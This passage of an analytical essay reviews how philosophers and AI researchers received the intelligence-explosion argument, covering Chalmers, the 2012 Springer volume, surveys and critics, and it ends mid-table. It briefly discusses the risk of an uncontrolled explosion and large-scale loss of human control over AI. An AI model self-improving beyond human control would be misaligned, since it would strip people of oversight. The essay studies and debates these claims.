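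Chalmers similarly concluded that if people come to care about their uploaded successors as they now care about their own futures, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival. This follows from the extreme view only because that view lowers the standard for ordinary survival. The view offers no comfort to someone who wants to know whether they would really still be there, beyond the claim that the question has no deep answer even for people who keep their brains.

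### What philosophers think

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 931 professional philosophers were asked about the teletransporter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned toward survival and 31% toward death. Among those who favored a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favored a biological one.

The 2020 survey covered a broader group of philosophers and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation:

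| Case | Survival | Death | Other | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, with new matter | 35% | 40% | 25% | about 1,580 |
| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 18% | about 1,020 |

About twice as many philosophers regarded uploading as death as regarded it as survival. They were more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter, as one would expect given that the teletransporter builds another biological brain. Doubts about whether the emulation would be conscious may explain some of the pessimism, but probably not all of it, since 39% said that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% rejected this when the survey asked which beings are conscious.

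The organizers did not ask philosophers to explain their answers. They also did not specify whether the emulation replaces the brain gradually or all at once, so the results do not show how many philosophers would agree with Chalmers and Weber that the speed of replacement could determine whether a person survives.

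## The 2012 Springer volume and the argument from accelerating technology

The Springer volume had a much looser subject than the commentaries on Chalmers's article, which addressed a single argument with numbered premises. It covered Kurzweil's technology curves, biological enhancement and uploading as well as Good's machines. Its editors, Eden and colleagues, noted that writers disagreed about what would cause a singularity, when it would happen and even whether it was an event or a period. They wanted to turn the idea into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

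### How the editors made the book

The editors sent fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, mathematicians, philosophers and futurists. These are some of them, slightly shortened:

- What exactly does the hypothesis claim, and could evidence refute it?
- What is accelerating, and by which measure?
- Is Moore's law on a par with the laws of thermodynamics?
- What are the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion, and how likely is one?
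- Could there be a singularity in a single activity, such as playing chess or driving?

According to Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, their announcement of the book, they invited the essays and commentaries and put them through peer review. The volume is dated 2012, although Springer published the hardcover in April 2013. After an overview by Eden, Moor, Steinhart and the philosopher David Pearce, it has nineteen chapters in four parts:

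| Part | Subject | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| I | Whether machines will become superintelligent | 4 |
| II | What such machines would value | 5 |
| III | Superintelligence through enhanced or uploaded people | 4 |
| IV | Skepticism | 6 |

Seventeen of the nineteen chapters have at least one comment, often by a critic. Several contributors comment on one another's chapters, and Vinge comments on three of the skeptical ones. Readers therefore get an objection right after the claim, but the chapter's authors have no chance to answer it.

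### Acceleration plus discontinuity

The editors selected manuscripts for the book by looking for two ideas, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration is a growth rate that rises over time in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history. The editors treated the two together as necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to be about a technological singularity. A skeptic's chapter could also qualify by arguing against either idea.

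This definition is too broad, because it includes changes that required nothing more intelligent than a person. Hanson estimates that the economy's doubling time fell from 900 years to 15 around the Industrial Revolution, and few people would deny that it was a turning point. The editors themselves trace both ideas to Alvin and Heidi Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*, which was about the shift from factories to knowledge as the main source of wealth.

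"Discontinuity" also has several meanings in the overview: a historical turning point, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, or a level at which IQ scores become meaningless. A smooth exponential curve has no break, so acceleration alone does not produce a discontinuity in any of these senses.

The definition also fits Chalmers's core sense poorly. The series in which each machine gains a tenth of the human level and needs eleven days to build the next reaches AI++ in thirty years, so it is a singularity by Chalmers's definition. Its growth speeds up once, when the series begins, and the graph is a straight line after that, whereas the editors had in mind an upward curve that leads to the break.

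### The argument from acceleration

The overview sets out the argument that made Kurzweil famous:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation will probably happen.

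The argument is inductive, because it extends a pattern from the past into the future. Good's argument relies on what a machine could do once it surpassed people, and would be just as strong if technology had improved at a constant rate since the Stone Age. The conclusions also differ, because cheap energy and genetic medicine might transform society as radically as described in step 4 without any machine designing a better machine.

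Step 3 needs more than acceleration. If an economy's growth rate rose from 2% to 2.1% over thirty years, growth would be accelerating, but the economy would end up only slightly larger than if it had grown at a steady 2%. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say how much acceleration they expect and in what.

The method is older than computers. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, using coal consumption to measure progress. Eden and colleagues report that Adams later used similar formulas to place the singularity at about 2025, which they note is close to modern forecasts. Coal consumption turned out to be a poor guide to twenty-first-century technology, so this agreement counts more against the method than in favor of the date.

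### Modis on S-curves

The physicist and futurist Theodore Modis attacked the second premise. He had a personal interest in the matter, because Kurzweil had built a central chart in *The Singularity Is Near* on data that Modis had collected. Modis argued that natural growth is logistic and follows an S-curve, since its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains. Sales of a new product rise as word spreads, then slow as the supply of new buyers runs out. The formula is

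*X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))*

where *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* the midpoint and *a* the steepness. When growth has covered a fraction *p* of the way to the ceiling, the exponential that the curve resembles early on is higher by a factor of only 1/(1 − *p*). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis considered large enough for most people to notice.

Modis concluded that computing and similar technologies could grow only about tenfold more, but his calculation gives a minimum for future growth, not a maximum. If a curve still looks exponential, it has reached less than about 13% of its ceiling, so at least a sevenfold increase remains, and the data do not rule out a millionfold one.

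To get an upper limit, Modis assumed that a growing process has no serious effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. He found similar fractions for American oil production (7%) and world population (8%). But the rule fails for computers, which clearly had a serious effect on society by 1990. The rule would allow only about tenfold growth after that, but doubling every two years made chips about a thousand times more complex by 2010.

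Some of his forecasts can now be checked:

- **Chips:** Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before leveling off in the late 2020s. The newest processor on his chart, from 2012, had about 3 billion, which would put the ceiling below 25 billion. By the figures Thorstad cites, the best circuits had 114 billion in 2022.
- **Internet use:** He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years. About two-thirds of the world's population is now online.

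Modis was right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever. These failures show how hard it is to locate a ceiling before growth starts to slow.

### Counting milestones

Modis also tried to measure change over the whole history of the universe. He combined lists of turning points from more than a dozen sources and found 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, then

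*change = constant ÷ years until the next milestone*

so milestones that come closer together must each bring more change. Both an exponential and an S-curve fit the past well, but they give very different forecasts:

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential column, each gap is a little less than half the length of the previous one. As in the speed explosion, infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time, ending around 2022. Modis saw no milestone in 2009 comparable to the Internet or the discovery of DNA's structure, and he preferred the S-curve.

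The exponential forecast has failed, but that doesn't show that the S-curve is right, because the list of milestones is so subjective. One source was Modis's own guesses, and another came from a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. If the arrival of capable AI counts as the 29th milestone, both forecasts missed. The data support neither curve if the acceleration is an illusion, which Modis himself suggested was possible, since people remember recent events better than distant ones.

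### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a position he did not hold. His "law of accelerating returns" applies only to the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so Modis's figures on car accidents, AIDS deaths and national income were irrelevant. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but said that when one nears its limit, engineers switch to another, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. The number of calculations per second that a dollar buys had therefore risen exponentially, or faster, for more than a century.

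He also denied measuring intelligence by hardware speed alone. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold improvement, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

Kurzweil's choice of measure is better than Modis's, because what matters is how much computation people can afford, not how many people are online. But he too quickly dismissed Modis's point that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. In that case, each new technology brings smaller gains than the last, so switching to it does not restore the old rate of growth. Kurzweil replied that physics allows a further improvement of trillions of times, but engineers may stop far short of that limit.

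Kurzweil's reply also narrows the argument. The first premise was about technological progress in general, but he defends it only for information technology. To conclude that our bodies, societies and economies will change radically, he has to show that better computers will cause those changes. He thought they would, because researchers were learning how the brain works and could build intelligent machines on the same principles. But that is a claim about AI research, and trends in computing costs cannot establish it.

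On this point, Vinge's brief comment on Modis is more helpful than Kurzweil's long one. Vinge asked what level of hardware and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. A ceiling on progress matters only if it is below that level.

### The slowdown hypothesis

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, two cognitive scientists, argued that AI research tends to slow down as it succeeds, because each advance reveals components of intelligence that nobody had considered. The discovery of brain cells that respond to the orientation of lines looked like a big step toward artificial vision, but these cells turned out to handle only a small, simple part of vision. Researchers then had to study motion, color, attention and face recognition separately.

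Plebe and Perconti expressed this mathematically. They scored a machine's performance on each known mental process from 0 to 1 and defined its distance from full intelligence as

*D = the sum, over all known processes, of (1 − performance)*

Research reduces each term, but every few years it also adds new ones. A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that every field halves its remaining gap in eight years, and that the number of fields doubles over the same period:

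| Year | Fields | Total distance | Distance closed in the next eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.75 | 1.375 |
| 24 | 8 | 5.375 | about 2.7 |

The goal gets further away even though every field is improving. In a milder version of the model, where later processes matter less and new ones appear more rarely, the distance to the goal stays roughly constant for a century.

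However, the last column of the table shows that research is speeding up. The total distance grows only because researchers keep adding to the list of things a machine must do, and the machine never gets worse at anything. If the list had been complete from the start, the distance could only have fallen. Plebe and Perconti concede that *D* is not an absolute measure, but they don't draw this conclusion. Their model usefully explains why forecasters keep underestimating the remaining distance, but it does not show a slowdown.

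Yudkowsky objected that the model conflicts with history. Evolution took far less time to get from early hominids to humans than from the first brains to early hominids, not a hundred times as long. So roughly constant selection pressure produced increasing returns, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for returns to fall sharply just above the human level. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average, which is enough to double the number of neutrons in fewer than 1,200 generations.

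The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but it covers a single lineage, and we look back on it only because it succeeded. It also does not show whether the multiplication factor for AI is above or below 1, the question Thorstad and his critics later argued about. Yudkowsky was right that the model leaves out feedback, since people do all the research in it. Plebe and Perconti defended this omission by saying that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm. One has since done so, producing the matrix multiplication method on Ord's list, so their defense no longer holds.

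### Muehlhauser and Salamon's case

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defended the intelligence explosion without the argument from acceleration. They assumed neither that Moore's law would continue nor that progress in AI would speed up. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100.
2. If it arrives, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI.
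3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

For the first claim, they considered how much to infer from the 56 years of AI research that had not yet produced human-level AI. Suppose AI had the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance were 10%, the probability of 56 years without success would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If it were 1%, the probability would be 57%. The record is therefore strong evidence against expecting AI almost immediately, but it gives little reason to favor a wait of 200 years over one of two million, or the reverse. They treated the result only as a starting point for weighing other evidence.

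To support the second claim, they listed advantages that software has over brains. An AI can run on a computer the size of a warehouse, and its signals travel much faster than those in nerves, which move at 75 meters per second at most. Its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. If one AI becomes 10% better at earning money than the rest, copies of it can replace all the others. An AI that is better than people at designing AI also has a reason to improve itself, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

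These are good reasons to expect machines to surpass us, but they don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. For the details of that process, Muehlhauser and Salamon refer readers to Chalmers, whose argument depends on the proportionality thesis. They mention that discoveries may become harder to make, but only as a possible delay in reaching human-level AI. The same difficulty could slow the machines' improvement afterward.

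Hanson, who wrote the printed comment, again saw an ordinary conflict between generations, with very little that was specific to AI. Humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster as a result, so older generations increasingly live alongside powerful younger ones whose values they dislike. He described the authors' wish to fix the values of future machines as "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. He doubted that it was feasible, though he admitted that it deserved consideration. The authors had partly anticipated him by noting in a footnote that earlier conflicts between generations did not threaten the whole species. Hanson's comment does not challenge their second claim, because he never disputes that machines could improve themselves rapidly.

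### Loosemore and Goertzel on bottlenecks

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel started from a list of possible bottlenecks that Anders Sandberg had posted to a futurist mailing list. They assumed that engineers had already built a machine with roughly human abilities that understood its own design. They asked what might prevent a rise from human-level intelligence, which they called 1*H*, to 100*H* or 1,000*H*. A 1,000*H* machine could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day if the whole gain were in speed.

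Loosemore and Goertzel answered the objections one by one:

- **Money:** Governments and companies would pour funds into any machine that came close to this level, for fear that a rival would get there first.
- **Complex software:** Even if the machine could not improve its own program, it could run the same program on faster hardware.
- **Scarce hardware:** If the first machine needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first. Costs would fall, and the explosion would start later.
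- **Communication:** Signals between neurons are so slow that a machine built like a brain could run about a thousand times faster before the speed of light became a problem.
- **Slow experiments:** Laboratories complain about a shortage of scientists, not about the slowness of nature. It would be a strange coincidence if they had reached both limits at once.

The reply about money is convincing. The replies about software and communication show only that machines could think faster, so they support a speed explosion more than an intelligence explosion. The reply about experiments is the weakest. If scientists are scarce today, adding more of them will help until experiments become the bottleneck. That could happen after a twofold speedup or a thousandfold one, and the coincidence argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that they don't know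 where the limit is, yet conclude that an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

In his comment, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned their assumption that the first machine must understand its own design. People don't understand how their own brains produce intelligence, and someone who builds a neural network may not understand how it reaches its decisions. Bishop was right, but his point doesn't help the skeptics much. If people can build a network without understanding it, a machine might build a better one the same way.

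### The AAAI panel

The first skeptical chapter is an interim report from a panel of leading AI researchers. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened the panel in 2008, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired it. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

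Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It still recommended research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Other members studied nearer-term problems, such as criminals or hostile governments using AI to gather information about people and attack them. They knew of no such attacks but advised researchers to prepare for them.

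The panel's skepticism is evidence of what prominent researchers believed in 2009. It carries less weight as an argument, because in its interim report the panel urges scientists to explain to the public why they feel comfortable but never gives those reasons. Itamar Arel, a computer scientist who had written a chapter for Part I, attributed the panel's attitude to disappointment after decades without a breakthrough. He warned that simply dismissing the more extreme scenarios might turn out to be a historic mistake. Arel's explanation doesn't refute the panel's judgment, but his warning is a fair one for anyone who expects progress to stay slow because it was slow in the past.

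### The charge of religion

Other skeptics said that belief in the singularity is religious. Critics had long called it "the rapture of the nerds". Diane Proudfoot, who concentrates on Kurzweil, treats it as a form of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation will soon replace the present world with a perfect one. She opens with the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 called for a new religion founded on science. The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil, who has described God as the end point of evolution.

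A prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Many religions promise eternal life, but that is not evidence about whether medicine can slow aging. The comparison is an objection only if critics show that believers rely on faith where they need evidence.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make that charge directly. They compare belief in the singularity to fideism, the view in some Christian traditions that faith does not need the support of evidence or reason. The charge has three parts:

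1. People believe that the singularity will happen.
2. No argument or evidence makes this belief reasonable.
3. They believe it anyway.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second part, because if that part is true, the belief is unjustified whether or not it resembles a religion, and if it is false, the comparison fails. Bringsjord and colleagues offered some support for the second part in a comment on a chapter by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected something like a singularity by about 2040 and cited faster computers and a series of prizes won by neural networks. They answered that faster computers do not supply the right programs, and that recognizing handwriting has nothing to do with consciousness, free will or conversation. They said they would take notice when a machine could debate them sensibly in real time.

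This is a reasonable criticism of Schmidhuber's timetable, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Chalmers gave reasons for each of his premises and named the ones he was unsure of. Muehlhauser and Salamon changed their estimates in response to evidence, and Yudkowsky gave up his prediction of 2021. People who hold a belief on faith don't usually do that. Some of the evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues found missing in 2012 has also since appeared, because today's language models can hold the kind of debate they asked for.

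The editors printed a comment by Heylighen after Proudfoot's chapter, and comments by Vinge and Michael Anissimov after the one on fideism. In his earlier comment on Modis, Vinge admitted to having "only intuition and hope" about the future on a cosmic scale, but he cited good progress along several lines of research as evidence for the rise of superhuman intelligence. A skeptic can dispute that evidence without mentioning religion.

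### Reviews and testable claims

The publisher's page for the book quotes only favorable reviews. Hutter, who had also written for the symposium, was glad that the subject had finally become "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable". David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, saw signs of a new academic field but called the subject immature. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey regretted that nobody had asked whether self-improvement of the required kind might be provably impossible, like Turing's problem of determining whether any given program will stop. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the volume in the journal *Minds and Machines*. His reference list contains only *The Singularity Is Near* and his own book on forecasting from very long-run history, both closer to the argument from acceleration than to Good's.

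The editors did get some testable claims, most of them about acceleration. Modis gave dates and ceilings, several of which have proved wrong. Kurzweil named a quantity that anyone can keep measuring, calculations per second per dollar. If its growth slowed for several decades, that would be strong evidence against his law.

The defenders of an intelligence explosion offered much less. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought their claim about AI in this century was reasonable, but called it "not scientific" because technological forecasting was not advanced enough. Loosemore and Goertzel declined to define intelligence precisely and were willing to call a century-long rise an explosion. Both chapters describe what would happen after machines reach the human level, so nobody could test their main prediction in 2012.

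Such a claim can still be partly testable in advance if it depends on something measurable, such as how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. The editors had asked for the necessary and sufficient conditions for an explosion, which could have led contributors to consider that quantity. Loosemore and Goertzel proposed as one necessary condition that the machine understand its own design, and Bishop gave good reasons to doubt it. They did not say how large the returns to research would have to be. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took up that question in 2025.

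## Did academic treatment legitimize the argument or separate it from futurism?

Chalmers mainly wanted to legitimize the argument, while the editors of the Springer volume mainly wanted to separate it from the futurist movement. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that people outside universities had already discussed his main themes many times. He wanted to analyze those themes, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. The Springer editors complained on the book's website, in *About the Volume*, that a flood of speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the field's rigor, and gave this as their reason for inviting peer-reviewed essays.

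Academics can legitimize an argument by making it acceptable to discuss, by finding better reasons to believe it, or by persuading specialists that it is right. An argument may become acceptable to discuss without gaining any support. For example, philosophers have discussed Descartes's evil demon for almost four centuries, though hardly any believe it exists.

Separation can be partial. Philosophers can state the claim without the futurists' predictions but still use the word "singularity", or adopt a new word but work with the same people and write for the same readers. Separation can also help legitimize an argument, because academics may take Good's reasoning more seriously once it no longer comes with a date such as 2045.

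### The making of the symposium

Awret, the guest editor, wanted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, cognitive scientists and biologists, but also from futurists and science fiction writers. He invited some contributors, accepted submissions from others, and ended up with enough for two issues.

A notice circulated before publication named eight people among those who had agreed to write. Dennett, Prinz, McDermott and Kurzweil did, but Block, the philosopher Paul Churchland, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer and the technology writer Kevin Kelly are not among the final authors. Block's absence was a loss for the skeptics, since he had suggested at one of Chalmers's talks that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks".

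In 2012 Chalmers sorted the commentaries by their attitude to the singularity. The table applies his sorting to the 28 authors.

| Attitude | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a singularity as likely | none | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber | Tipler (physics) |
| Sympathetic | Bostrom, Corabi, Dainton, Schneider, Steinhart | Goertzel, Shanahan, Yampolskiy | Blackmore (psychology), Broderick and McCorduck (writers), Shulman (Singularity Institute), Voorhees (mathematics) |
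| Mildly skeptical | Dennett, Prinz | none | Hanson (economics) |
| Wholly skeptical | Bringsjord | Aleksander, McDermott | Greenfield (neuroscience), Heylighen (cybernetics), Nunn (psychiatry), Plotnitsky (cultural studies) |
| Not classified | Brown | none | none |

Five of the nine philosophers were sympathetic, and six of the eight AI researchers were favorable. These counts are poor evidence of what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed, because people who agree to write about the singularity are likely to find it more plausible than their colleagues do. The panel of leading AI researchers that met at Asilomar in 2009 was skeptical overall.

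By Chalmers's count, only about twelve of the 26 commentaries were mainly about whether there will be a singularity or human-level AI. Of the nine philosophers, only Bostrom, Bringsjord and Prinz wrote mainly about that question. Of the five sympathetic philosophers, Corabi, Schneider and Dainton wrote about personal identity, and Steinhart wrote about theology. The fifth, Bostrom, had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998. Their sympathy is therefore little evidence that Chalmers's premises had persuaded anyone new.

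Not every endorsement added support. According to Awret's summary, Frank Tipler argued that physics makes a singularity inevitable. He reasoned that disorder in a contracting universe cannot grow forever, and that only an intelligence explosion could supply the necessary cooling. But astronomers have found that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate.

The skeptics did not test the argument very thoroughly either. Only three of the seven who rejected it outright discussed its premises in detail, and nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The symposium is good evidence that academics of many kinds were willing to discuss a singularity in a journal, but it did much less to establish whether the argument works.

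### Is a 1% chance enough?

Some commentators questioned whether the subject deserved even this much attention. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important, and Dennett was more worried about our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

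How good this argument is depends on how much those hundred people can achieve. Suppose that they cost $15 million a year, or $1.5 billion over a century. Suppose also that if a singularity happens, their work will have lowered the chance that it kills everyone by one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

That is about $19,000 per life, which is very cheap. If the work lowers the chance of disaster by only one in a million, the expected number of lives saved falls to 80, and each life costs about $19 million. Most governments would consider that too expensive.

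Chalmers admitted that thinking about the singularity might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge this without doing a good deal of thinking first. That is a good reason to start, but it weakens if years of work produce nothing useful.

He also didn't say where the 1% comes from. Someone who thinks the growth assumptions are wild could put the chance at one in a million. It isn't a serious problem that advocates of other unlikely catastrophes could ask for a hundred people each too, because a hundred such topics would occupy only 10,000 people.

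Chalmers's argument is convincing because he asks for so little. Thorstad objects to something much larger, the singularity hypothesis's effect on charitable giving. He writes that it has helped shift donations from causes such as global health toward preventing catastrophes, including one caused by self-improving AI. The shift came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A 1% chance of a singularity does not justify this shift, because the money would otherwise have helped people in poor countries. Donors would need evidence that spending more on AI risk does more good.

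Someone who is 99% sure that there will be no singularity this century can accept Chalmers's argument for those hundred people. The argument makes it reasonable to study the singularity but gives no reason to expect one.

### Citations, reprints and critics

By August 2026, the citation database SciVal had recorded 427 citations of Chalmers's 2010 article. PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, listed 70 in February 2025. The databases cover different publications and the counts are from different dates, but the gap suggests that much of the academic attention came from outside philosophy.

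The citing works include articles in good philosophy journals, such as Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" in *Ethics* and Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" in *Philosophy and Technology*. Neither is mainly about an intelligence explosion. Wilkinson asks whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain but modest one. Thorstad's attack on Chalmers also counts as a citation, so the totals measure attention rather than agreement.

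According to the abstract on the Australian National University's page for the article, it encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. This would be direct evidence of legitimization if it came from an independent observer, but the abstract is probably an introduction to a reprint, since it refers to the article as a "chapter". It also gives no examples of philosophers who changed their attitude.

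The reprints came mostly from people already involved. In 2016 the publisher Imprint Academic combined the two special issues into a book by Chalmers and others, edited by Awret. Damien Broderick, who had written for the symposium, co-edited the 2014 collection *Intelligence Unbound*, which reprinted Chalmers's discussion of uploading.

A reviewer in the professional philosophy journal *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* judged *Intelligence Unbound* favorably and saw it as part of a growing literature that one might call "singularity studies". But only ten of the 29 contributors gave an academic affiliation in philosophy, and two of those were students. Most chapters were about uploading. The reviewer suggested that people had debated superintelligent AI for so long that perhaps little of general interest remained to say about it, but nobody had yet examined the proportionality thesis in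 any detail.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, endorsed the Springer volume in 2016 on the website of Eden and colleagues. He said that the arguments interested him less than the fact that "many serious people take this as a topic of interest". If serious people take up the subject because other serious people have done so, the argument can gain respectability even if it hasn't improved.

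Hostile publications are in some ways better evidence of legitimacy, because their authors had no wish to promote the idea. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga 2020) reprinted a special issue of the journal *Information* that reversed the arrangement of the 2012 symposium. Logan and Braga wrote a lead article against the singularity, then invited others to support or criticize it. The collection has 18 articles from both sides, including one by Yampolskiy.

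Logan and Braga argued that advocates ignore much of what human intelligence includes, such as curiosity, intuition, purpose and humor. They also gave an example from the study of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. A detector in Washington State picked up a signal from two merging neutron stars, but a glitch made automated software reject the matching signal in Louisiana. The scientists found it only because one of them checked the data himself. Logan and Braga concluded that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence. The example is a reason for people to check that software's output, but one program's mistake is no evidence about what every future machine will be unable to do.

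Thorstad's article is a more serious sign of academic acceptance. It appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, and treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the main philosophical defenders of the hypothesis. Thorstad thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", yet he considered it worth a full article. In 2005, a philosopher who wanted to attack the hypothesis would have had to start with Kurzweil's bestseller or a website. Chalmers later set out the argument in numbered premises, so Thorstad could name the one he rejected.

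### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers provide better evidence of specialists' opinions than the symposium does. Müller and Bostrom conducted the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to Thorstad, the typical respondent among the most-cited researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Respondents overall expected superintelligence to follow within about 30 years.

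These answers fit Chalmers's timetable, but they do not show that the respondents accepted his argument, because the survey did not measure the reasons for their expectations. A respondent could expect superintelligence within 30 years because they think people will keep improving machines, without believing that each machine will design a better one.

Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and they may also have differed from the researchers who did not. In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part, and they urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided".

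Thorstad cites this survey and a later one to explain why he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. He does not treat them as support for the growth that would have to follow, and he describes those who endorse the singularity hypothesis as a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers. The surveys therefore supported Chalmers's first premise more than his third.

The surveys of AI experts owe little to the symposium. Other researchers had already surveyed AI experts in 2009, before Chalmers's article appeared. When Müller and Bostrom, who both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, invited experts to take their survey, they said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*.

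### Searle and Floridi

Two well-known philosophers outside the symposium thought the discussion was confused or a distraction. John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in 2014. Drawing on the view behind his Chinese room argument, he wrote that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own. People could program robots to kill, but he thought it unrealistic to imagine superintelligent computers deciding by themselves to destroy us.

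Chalmers had tried to avoid this dispute by measuring intelligence through behavior. His approach is better for judging danger, because Omohundro's chess robot is just as dangerous whether or not it really wants to win.

Searle's objection matters much more to people who plan to upload themselves. If he is right, a person who uploads dies and leaves behind a machine with no mind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Nicholas Agar based an argument on this possibility in *Intelligence Unbound*, which he called "Searle's Wager". As in Pascal's wager about God, Agar weighed the possible losses and gains without first settling who is right. He concluded that the possible losses outweigh the gains, so even someone who thinks Searle is probably wrong may have good reason not to upload.

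In a 2016 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, compared believers in the singularity to a church. He was almost as critical of their opponents, who are certain that no machine could be truly intelligent. He thought true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible, because nobody had any idea how to engineer it. He also called the preoccupation with it a distraction from real problems.

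Chalmers agreed in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but he allowed centuries for finding them. Floridi underestimated the possibility that engineers could build intelligent systems without first understanding intelligence, and machine learning has since made his confidence hard to defend. The objection that the singularity is a distraction is stronger, because attention and money are limited. Chalmers's argument for a hundred researchers meets that objection when so few people are involved, but not at the scale that worries Thorstad.

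Floridi's 2016 essay also suggests that academic philosophy had done little to separate the argument from futurism for general readers. Chalmers had cited an article that Floridi co-wrote on the morality of artificial agents, so the two had some familiarity with each other's fields. Yet Floridi still mainly criticized a movement of believers rather than the argument's premises.

### What Chalmers left out

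Chalmers's text clearly separates the argument from futurism. He dropped three things that had made the popular idea famous: near dates, forecasts based on hardware trends, and the claim that all technology is accelerating. He explained that moving from decades to centuries made the prediction "conservative rather than radical". Because he didn't rely on a near date, his premises were unaffected when 2021, the year in which Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity, passed without one. But the longer timescale also makes his conclusion much harder to test, since the world could go without superintelligence for a long time before anyone could say he was wrong.

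Chalmers recalls being fascinated in 1997 by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point. He regretted that this idea was less prominent in later discussions, but his own definition of the singularity doesn't require it.

The symposium also helped separate the argument from science fiction. Broderick's commentary surveyed fiction about the singularity, and Chalmers noticed that very few of the works include machines that design better machines. Most only depict minds greater than ours. The closest match was John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people fight off aliens by building machines that design ever smarter machines. Chalmers found less of this than one might expect even in Vinge's fiction.

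But Chalmers kept some of the futurism. He devoted much of the article to uploading, and he ended by advising readers to upload gradually if they live long enough and to hope for reconstruction if they don't. A reader can accept every premise of Good's argument without wanting to be uploaded, but the article presented the argument together with advice on digital immortality.

### What other writers meant by the word

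Chalmers's narrow use of "singularity" did not become standard, as some later academic definitions show.

| Writers | What they mean by "singularity" | How this differs from Chalmers's core sense |
|---|---|---|
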